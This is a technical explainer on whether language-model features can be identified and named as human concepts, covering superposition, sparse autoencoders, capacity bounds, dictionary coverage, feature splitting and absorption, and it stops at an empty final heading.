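# Whether features in large language models can be identified and named at the level of human concepts

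## What features and concepts are, and how researchers look for them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer chooses the design and training procedure but not what the network learns, and the result is billions of unlabeled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is research that aims to work out what those numbers do. Much of it consists of breaking a model's internal activity into units called features and describing each in a few ordinary words, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". How far this can succeed depends partly on what counts as a feature, and researchers use that word for several different things.

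### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, sometimes about a hundred. The list the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that all the layers share. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it instead of replacing it. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the token's starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

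Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information between tokens, so the activation for "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part, or MLP ("multi-layer perceptron"), then works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a table of weights to get a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second table to return it to the stream's length. The classic function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. A neuron "fires" on a token when it has a large value for that token.

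ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron may have a distinct function. Nothing comparable singles out the individual entries of the residual stream. Rotating all its axes and adjusting the weights to match would give a model with exactly the same outputs. It is therefore natural to look for directions there, where a direction is a fixed set of proportions across all the entries. A neuron is the simplest kind of direction, with all the weight on one entry.

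### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but only some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found many that did, including detectors for curves and for dog heads. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, so the neuron was not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

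Neurons like this are called polysemantic (a monosemantic neuron responds to only one thing), and language models have them too. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make computations hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

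*Zoom In* also suggests why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in one neuron. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They guessed that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs because the two rarely appear together.

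### What "feature" and "concept" mean

After neurons failed as the unit of analysis, researchers began using "feature" to mean whatever the right unit was. They now use the word in three senses, often within one paper.

The word "feature" can mean a property of text that is defined independently of any model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text. The number might indicate whether the text is a question or how positive its sentiment is.

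"Feature" can mean something in the model, usually a direction that the model uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the activation of such a feature must predict that a concept is present, and that changing the feature must change the model's behaviour accordingly.

"Feature" can also mean a unit that an analysis tool has produced. A better word for this is "latent", which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) mostly use in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A latent is a candidate for a feature of the model, and showing that it is one requires separate evidence.

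Features are awkward to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered "any function of the input", which is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. They also considered "a property that humans understand", which is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure nobody has noticed yet. They tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

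A human concept is a category that people recognise and can apply to new cases, such as "sarcasm" or "London borough". Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including those that humans have no words for. The difference matters because a short English description leads the reader to think of a human concept, even if the unit in the model doesn't match one.

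### Two hypotheses

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent features as directions in activation space. In its strong form, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

In its weaker form, the linear representation hypothesis is that some features correspond to directions in a model's internal activations. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems assigned to words. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near the embedding for "queen". Another reason to expect such directions is that most of a transformer's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in one step.

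Garg and colleagues distinguish two claims within the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that activations are sums of feature directions. The second is that some weighted sum of an activation's entries recovers each feature's strength. The weights that recover a feature need not match the feature's direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". There is good evidence for the weak form. Researchers have found directions that track many different concepts, and adding such a direction to the activations often changes a model's output in the expected way. Barez and colleagues argue against the strong form, citing a growing list of representations that single directions do not describe well. They treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

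According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The directions that represent these features can't all be perpendicular, since a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere with one another, so when one is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. The model can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any token.

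Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks in 2022. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour, which the network has to filter out.

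Superposition in a layer of neurons makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but an example from Bricken and colleagues shows that they can also arise without it. In the example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss drops to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and some work from 2026 disputes the premise that their neurons are so hard to name.

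### How a sparse autoencoder works

If both hypotheses hold, activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a very large set, and researchers must recover that set from the activations alone. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. The usual tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger methods partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover structure that the model itself cannot access.

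An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every latent:

z = ReLU(E x + a)

*E* is a table of weights with one row per latent, and *a* is a list of offsets, usually negative, which keep weak matches from counting. The result *z* is the sparse code, a long list made up mostly of zeros. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

x̂ = D z + b

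Each column of *D* is one latent's direction, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *E*, *a*, *D* and *b* to make this loss small:

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The distance term rewards an accurate copy of the input, and the other term penalizes using many latents. The number λ sets the balance between them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that ReLU removes negative values but lets many small positive ones through, so without the penalty the SAE could copy its input well without separating anything. If the penalty is too large, the copy becomes inaccurate.

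In a made-up example, far smaller than any real one, the activation is x = (4, 4, 1, 1), the dictionary has eight latents, and *b* is zero. For simplicity, each latent's encoder weights equal its direction. Latent 1 therefore has strength 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 = 5.

| Latent | Direction | Offset | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | −0.6 | 5 | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
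| 2 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −3 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 4 to 8 | various | various | 0 | none |

The contributions add up to (4, 4, 0.6, 0.8). The copy is off by 0.4 and 0.2 in the last two places, so the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The strengths sum to 7, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.07 and the loss is 0.27.

Every direction in the table has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could cut the penalty by halving all the strengths and doubling all the directions, without turning off any latents. The penalty uses the sum of strengths as a stand-in for the *number* of active latents, because that number does not change when a strength moves slightly and so cannot guide training by small adjustments. But penalising the sum also weakens latents that should fire strongly. Later designs avoid this. A top-k SAE, for instance, keeps the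 *k* largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero.

An SAE's dictionary size is the number of latents it has, which is eight in the example. Its L0 is the number of latents active per token, which is three in the example and in practice an average over many tokens. The researcher chooses the dictionary size and sets the sparsity through λ or *k*. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

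The loss used to train an SAE does not measure whether a person could name its latents, so it is an empirical finding that many of them look nameable. After training, a person or another language model names a latent by examining the texts on which it fires.

To build a linear probe, researchers instead start with a concept. They label texts for it, then fit one set of weights so that the weighted sum of an activation's entries predicts the label. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

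### Three questions that can have different answers

"Can features be identified and named?" runs together three questions.

*Is there a definite unit?* Leask and colleagues say that units in the most ambitious sense would form a set that is unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They doubt that SAEs supply such a set. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign of something real. A low loss cannot settle the question because, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, an SAE's training shows that a sparse description of the activations exists, and other descriptions might do equally well.

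Researchers can test whether a short description predicts when a unit fires, even if the unit is one arbitrary choice among many. For example, they can check whether "citations in scientific papers" predicts where a latent fires on new text. Joshi and colleagues warn that success on this test establishes only a correlation. To find out how the unit affects the model's output, researchers have to intervene by switching it off or turning it up and seeing what changes.

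A description of a feature can be accurate without naming a concept that people already use. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and blur on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues could describe these neurons in a sentence and test the description, but nobody had that category in mind beforehand. A label can also name a familiar concept that the feature only partly matches. A latent labelled "London borough" might fire on Hackney and Camden, miss Bexley, and respond to a few Manchester suburbs. The label would predict the latent's behaviour on most text, but the latent would still not match a Londoner's concept of a borough.

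## How many concepts there are, and how many features a model can hold

There is no agreed count of human concepts, and there probably can't be one, because people keep making new concepts by combining old ones. The *wnstats* page for WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, lists 18,156 adjective meanings and 82,115 noun meanings in version 3.0, enough for about 1.5 billion adjective-noun pairs. Most of those pairs are nonsense, but "hostile takeover" and "wooden bridge" are concepts, and so are longer combinations such as "an apology that blames the other person".

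People can also divide concepts as finely as they like. London has boroughs, boroughs have neighbourhoods, and neighbourhoods have streets, and nothing makes any of these levels the last one that counts as a concept. Lexicographers face the same choice when they decide how many meanings a word has. WordNet lists an average of 2.17 meanings per verb, but its editors could have drawn finer distinctions and listed four.

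Lexical databases give a rough idea of how many concepts there are. Open English Wordnet, a free successor to the original WordNet database, currently has 120,564 sets of synonyms, each standing for one meaning. It mostly covers things that have a dictionary word, so it is no guide to categories like "code with a missing bracket" or "the second half of a rhyming couplet", which would be useful for a language model to represent. According to Open English Wordnet's *Downloads* page, the 2025 edition moved proper nouns to a separate resource, and a "2025+" edition adds a selection of them back, so whether a name like London is included may depend on the edition.

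English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles. A large share of them are about particular people, places, species and films, and few are about tones of voice or patterns of grammar. Article counts also depend heavily on who is writing, so they aren't a reliable measure of how many concepts a language's speakers have. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles, nearly all of them started by automatic programs, while the Dutch one has 2.2 million.

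By these measures, the number of concepts ranges from about a hundred thousand to several million, and counting simple combinations raises it into the billions. A language model can discuss many of these concepts, but its activations have only thousands of dimensions.

### How many features fit

Researchers use "capacity" for several different things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists seven. The simplest is the ratio of features to dimensions, which doesn't show whether the features can be read back. Even well-separated directions can be useless for storing features. Suppose three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, the other two give readings of −0.5, which a ReLU correctly turns into zeros. But when all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, which is also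 the activation when none of them is active, so no decoding method can tell the two cases apart.

How many features fit therefore depends on how many can be active together. Garg and colleagues build this into their theorems. They take *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once with strengths between −1 and 1, and ask how many dimensions *d* a layer needs so that each feature's strength can be read to within an error ε. The guarantee has to cover every possible combination of *k* active features. Up to constant factors, the answers are:

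- with any decoding method, d = k log(m/k) is enough
- with linear decoding, d = k² log m is enough
- with linear decoding, about d = (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary

The first of these is an older result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. It assumes only linear representation, meaning that the activation is a sum of feature directions. The decoder picks the set of feature strengths with the smallest total from all the sets that would produce the activation exactly. This requires a new search for every activation.

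The other two results also require linear accessibility, which means that one fixed weighted sum per feature must recover the feature's value for every text. The next layer can use a linearly accessible feature immediately, but linear accessibility takes more dimensions than linear representation alone. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for linear representation alone and roughly quadruples those needed for linear accessibility.

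A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how much the decoder can matter. Two on-or-off features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is the first feature's strength minus the second's. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both features correctly unless both are on, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder never explains more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are.

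### Why the bound for linear decoding holds

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. A coin flip sets each entry of a feature's direction to +1/√d or −1/√d, so every direction has length 1. Reading a feature means taking the weighted sum of the activation's entries, with the feature's direction as the weights. The result is the feature's true strength plus a little interference from every other active feature, in proportion to how much the two directions overlap.

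If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then *k* active features can't produce more than ε of interference in total, even if they all push the same way. So it remains to check that random directions overlap this little. The overlap of two random directions is an average of *d* coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the chance that such an average strays beyond some limit μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of features. Adding up the chances for all of them (a "union bound") gives at most m² exp(−dμ²/2), and once this is below 1, some set of directions must exist in which no pair overlaps too much. With μ = ε/k, this happens when

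d > 4k² ln(m)/ε²

The lower bound shows that no arrangement can manage with far fewer dimensions, even if it uses different directions for writing a feature and for reading it. Garg and colleagues show that if *d* is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about networks of connected points then implies that some feature receives that much interference from at least 2*k* others. At least *k* of those must push in the same direction, and an input with exactly those features active breaks the guarantee. The bound still holds for on-or-off features when the decoder adds an offset and a ReLU. This is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, because the decoder there fails when both features are on, and a guarantee for every combination has to cover that case.

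### A worked example

Suppose there are ten million features, 20 of them are active at once, and the allowed error is 0.5. If a feature is either 0 or 1, an error below 0.5 is just small enough to tell whether it is on.

Each pair of directions may overlap by at most 0.5/20 = 0.025. The natural logarithm of ten million is 16.1, so the formula gives 4 × 400 × 16.1/0.25, or about 103,000 dimensions. A large open model might have 8,192, which by this estimate is far too few for ten million features.

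That is a very unusual worst case, though. There are about 10¹²¹ ways to choose 20 features out of ten million, and the guarantee covers all of them, including the ones where all 20 overlaps have the same sign. In 8,192 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√8192, or about 0.011. Some overlaps are positive and some negative, so 20 of them typically add up to about √20 × 0.011, or 0.05, which is a tenth of the allowed error.

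Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this observation into a theorem. The guarantee now only has to hold with high probability for any given set of active features, and the number of dimensions required then grows with *k* instead of *k*². Without noise, it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the chance that any of the *m* readings is off by more than ε. With a 1% chance of failure, the example needs about 3,400 dimensions, a thirtieth of the worst-case figure, and 8,192 is plenty.

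In this formula, the total number of features has little effect. Increasing it from ten million to ten billion raises the requirement from 3,400 to about 4,500, whereas increasing the number of active features from 20 to 300 raises it from 3,400 to about 51,000.

Nobody knows how many features are active on a typical token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from Anthropic, and found averages of fewer than 300 active latents per token. If 300 features were active at full strength in 8,192 dimensions, typical interference would be 0.19, and about 90,000 of the ten million features would give readings that were off by more than 0.5. Actual interference is probably lower, since Vompa reports that feature strengths in language models fall off steeply, and weak features interfere less. Still, the reassuring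 result for 20 active features can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

A trained model's directions aren't random, so its features may interfere more or less than random directions would. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the interference between two features as the product of three numbers: how much their directions overlap, how often both are active, and the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features that are never active together score zero, even if their directions nearly coincide. A model can therefore save room by overlapping features that are rarely active together, though it would still have to filter out false readings of inactive features, which this measure doesn't count. Overlap can even help. If "Christmas" and "December" point in similar directions, each makes the other easier to read.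 The overlap is a disadvantage in unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July", where "December" is absent.

A model could pack features more densely than a standard SAE can read, which would complicate any attempt to list them. The SAE's encoder takes one weighted sum per latent and applies a threshold, so according to Vompa it faces the limits of linear decoding. Transformers have many layers and can, in theory, decode step by step in a way that gets past those limits. Vompa proposes an SAE that refines its estimate over several passes, but whether language models store features this densely is an open question.

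### An estimate from token embeddings

To apply the theorems, we need to know how much overlap a model tolerates. Guha (2026) tries to measure this in *Representational Capacity* from a model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts from for each token in its vocabulary. These have as many dimensions as the residual stream and are easy to inspect because they don't depend on the input.

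Guha computes the overlap between every pair of embeddings. Most pairs are unrelated and have overlaps close to zero, while related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" form a tail of higher values. Guha takes the mean plus two standard deviations as the boundary between the two groups and treats it as the model's tolerance. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions, the tolerance is 0.0645.

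Guha first uses a standard formula for random directions to estimate how many directions the tolerance allows. Even with a constant fitted to simulations, the formula gives only 277, far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens. Guha then uses a computer to push up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in spaces of various sizes, and fits a new formula to the results. For Llama 2 7B, this formula gives about 40 million directions. The embeddings and the vectors that turn the final activations back into tokens would take up about 64,000 of them, leaving the rest for features.

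The figure of 40 million is uncertain because it extrapolates from 32,000 vectors by a factor of more than a thousand. A simpler formula in the same paper fits the simulations almost as well but gives about 2.2 billion for the same model. The estimates are also very sensitive to the tolerance. With 8,192 dimensions, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore recommends using capacity to compare models and warns against relying on the absolute values.

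The tolerance also doesn't fit the formula, which counts directions of which no pair overlaps by more than the tolerance. The tolerance used here is the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, so a small share of the embedding pairs exceed it. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that value is about 0.03, whether there are a thousand directions or a billion. For the 32,000 embeddings it is 0.0645, so they don't show that training packs directions more tightly than chance, which is Guha's explanation for why the standard formula fails.

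The method also assumes that features tolerate as much overlap as embeddings do, which Guha calls a hypothesis. Across dozens of open models, the tolerance was either below 0.1 or above 0.2. In the models above 0.2, the embeddings are so far from perpendicular that the formula gives meaningless results, such as 2 × 10²⁰ directions for a model with 2,048 dimensions.

### Capacity is not use

Even if the estimate were exact and Llama 2 7B had room for 40 million directions, the model could have fewer than one million features. Capacity is an upper limit set by geometry, and a model uses only the directions that are useful in training.

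Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks sometimes leave features out. What a network represents depends on its data as well as its width. In the experiments of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the number of represented features grew with the network's width until all features were represented, and the statistics of the data helped determine the width at which this happened.

A model also has to compute its features before it can store them, and this seems to be much harder. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem by Adler and Shavit about yes-or-no features. Under certain assumptions about depth and the number of weights, a network that must be able to compute any set of features from a given family can handle at most about n² features, where n is its width. The number of features it can store, by contrast, grows exponentially with width. So the exponential figures that people often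 quote for superposition apply more to storage than to computation.

Garg and colleagues point out that even if a layer stores an exponential number of readable features, the next layer computes only one weighted sum per neuron, so it can't pick out every feature individually. How later layers use so many features, if they do, remains unexplained.

Capacity is therefore a weak constraint. It doesn't rule out a large model having a separate direction for each of several million concepts, but it isn't evidence that any model does, so researchers have to examine a model to find out how many features it has.

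### How much the largest dictionaries cover

The best-known attempt is still from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. Many of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
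| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The researchers checked how completely the dictionaries covered a topic by giving the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noting the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Another run of the model wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. The description "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would be just specific enough to count, but "mid-20th century physicists" would not.

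Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many parts of the city, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs in their largest dictionary. They thought it quite likely that the full set of features, even for the one layer they studied, was orders of magnitude larger than their dictionaries.

The missing concepts tend to be those that appear rarely in text. Templeton and colleagues took between 100 and 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was similar in all four categories, and in each dictionary it was slightly below one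 divided by the number of live latents. That is about once in a million tokens for a dictionary with a million live latents, and about once in 12 million tokens for one with 12 million.

If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, or roughly 7,500 novels, then by this rule a dictionary needs about a billion live latents before it is likely to have one for that concept. That is 85 times as many as the largest of the three dictionaries has. If 65% of the latents were dead again, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, and the computing power needed for training is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of 85 × 85, or about 7,000. They estimated that getting all the features in all the layers would take much more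 computing power than training the model itself.

Ten trillion tokens of training data would contain such a concept ten thousand times, which may well be enough for the model to learn a good deal about it.

The rule is based on only three dictionaries for one layer of one model, so extending it to a billion latents is a big stretch. Some of the latents counted as dead in the largest dictionary may also just be rare. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of ten million, so it would almost certainly be counted as dead. And because the SAEs and the model had very similar training data, the experiment can't show whether the model lacks features for rare concepts or has them but the SAEs saw too few examples to learn them.

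### Building a concept from broader ones

That second possibility is plausible because a model can represent something specific by combining general features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The SAE's copy of the activation would still contain that information without a latent for New York City.

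A small number of features can represent many concepts in combination. Twenty independent yes-or-no features can distinguish just over a million things. If models work like this, the 1.5 billion adjective-noun pairs don't each need a feature, because a model can add up features for the adjectives and nouns as required. It might also represent the missing boroughs this way. Bexley could be "outer London" plus "south-east" plus a few others.

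This is a convincing answer to the worry about capacity, but only a partly convincing defence of the dictionaries. Someone reading the active latents would see "outer London" and "south-east" and have to work out that together they mean Bexley, even though Bromley fits both descriptions too. The model may well distinguish the two boroughs by how strongly each latent is active, but a list of short descriptions doesn't include those strengths. The more a model relies on combinations, the less one can learn by naming its features one at a time.

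The SAE's training also affects which concepts get their own latents. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and often appear together, each at strength 1. With one latent for each, the strengths sum to 2. A single latent that points halfway between them can produce the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises the sum of the strengths, so it favours the single latent, but only if the pair is common enough to justify using a latent for it. This might partly explain why frequent concepts get their own latents and rare ones don't. If so, the frequency rule reflects SAEs more than it reflects Claude 3 Sonnet.

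Only an intervention could show whether a model has a feature for Bexley or composes the concept from broader features. Researchers might, for instance, remove the broader features and check whether the model can still tell Bexley from its neighbours. The borough study didn't include such a test, so the 40% gap could be because the dictionary was too small, because the model composes the concepts, or because a latent existed but was vaguely described or ranked sixth.

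### Looking for rare concepts directly

Because training ever larger dictionaries takes so much compute, an alternative is to look for only some of a model's concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) introduced specialised SAEs, which aim to find the rare concepts of one subject area without a dictionary of billions of latents. According to Shu and colleagues, the method starts by searching a large collection of text for passages related to the chosen area. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of general text may appear once in a hundred thousand tokens of the right specialist text, so by the frequency rule quite a small dictionary could find it.

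The method also changes the loss to give rare concepts more weight. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch, so every example counts equally. Specialised SAEs use a "tilted" average, which gives extra weight to examples with a high loss. With a tilt of 1, each example is weighted in proportion to *e* raised to its loss, so if two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight. An SAE tends to reconstruct rare concepts badly, so the tilt pushes it to learn them. *Decoding Dark Matter* reports that specialised SAEs captured a larger proportion of rare concepts than standard SAEs trained on general text.

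This is a good way to study how a model represents a subject such as immunology. It doesn't help estimate the total, because someone has to choose the subject first, and concepts in areas nobody thought to search are missed.

As of late 2026, there is no reliable count of the features in any large language model. In a September review of the field, Shi and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries are now feasible but still aren't a dependable inventory. The number of latents in a dictionary doesn't provide a count either, because researchers choose it before training the dictionary. Larger dictionaries pick up new concepts. For example, the two larger ones for Claude 3 Sonnet had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. But larger dictionaries also split concepts that a smaller one already had into narrower ones, so 12 million live latents could represent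 far fewer than 12 million separate concepts.

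## Where one concept ends and the next begins

The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet has one latent for San Francisco. The middle one has two in its place, and the largest has eleven, each for something narrower. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it is common. Templeton and colleagues found the San Francisco latents by looking for latents with similar directions and related meanings. Bricken and colleagues had already seen splitting in their one-layer model, where a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary. One of these fired on letters and another on digits.

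The single San Francisco latent and each of the eleven might all have accurate names. We can't tell from the activations which dictionary is right, because the researcher chose the number of latents, and an SAE with more latents can usually describe the same activations with fewer latents active at a time.

Splitting a concept between latents can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Anyone looking for words that start with either can use both latents. Partial splitting is a problem because the general latent remains and still appears to cover the whole concept.

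### A general latent with holes in it

Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because the right answer is known for every word. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and a public collection of SAEs for it with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. The prompts gave examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and left the last answer blank. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations, then picked the latent that most resembled the probe.

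In one SAE, the best latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of S-words it fires on). The latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A different latent, which fires on "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

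The "short" latent contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Its overlap with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the activation. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

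Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It makes both names misleading, because the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", and the name "short" leaves out part of what its latent does. Inspecting the texts on which the general latent fires most strongly will not reveal the gap, because the missing words are not among them. Absorption would matter most if someone used a latent named "deception" to detect deception, because it could miss some cases.

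### Why training rewards the hole

A small example, adapted from a proof by Chanin and colleagues, shows where the hole comes from. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *w* the direction for the word "short". They are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "sun" is *s*, and the activation for "short" is *s* + *w*, since "short" also starts with S. Two dictionaries can copy both activations perfectly:

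| Dictionary | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Strengths on "sun" | Strengths on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | s | w | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| With absorption | s | (s + w)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 |

To produce the second row, latent 1 needs the encoder weights *s* − *w*, which give 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The copies are equally good, so the loss differs only in the penalty on the sum of strengths. That sum falls from 2 to 1.41 on "short" and stays the same on every other word, so absorption lowers the loss if "short" appears in the training text at all.

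The original proof lets the second latent's direction be longer than 1, which makes the saving larger. It also shows that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases, while the input is still reproduced perfectly. The same holds when directions must have length 1. Halfway to full absorption, for example, the strengths on "short" sum to 1.62. Training by small adjustments can therefore reach full absorption by lowering the loss at each step.

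The example depends on "short" never occurring without "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues checked this in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. Absorption was weaker when the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time. The general latent then still fired when both features were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. A variant of the top-k SAE, which has no penalty on strengths, also absorbed features. Leaving the general latent inactive frees one of the SAE's *k* places for another latent.

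The reverse can also happen, with one general latent replacing several specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026), which uses the word "absorption" for this case too, gives a formula for when it pays. Suppose *k* related features, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", are active together, and each differs from a shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. If every active latent costs λ, then *k* separate latents cost λ*k* and leave no error. A single "fruit" latent costs λ and leaves an error of *k*α². The two costs are equal at

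λ = α²k/(k − 1)

and above this value the single latent is cheaper. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.28 for ten. With one fruit there is no threshold, and the specific latent is always the cheaper choice. So the same data can favour "fruit" or "apple" depending on λ, which the researcher sets.

### How often absorption happens

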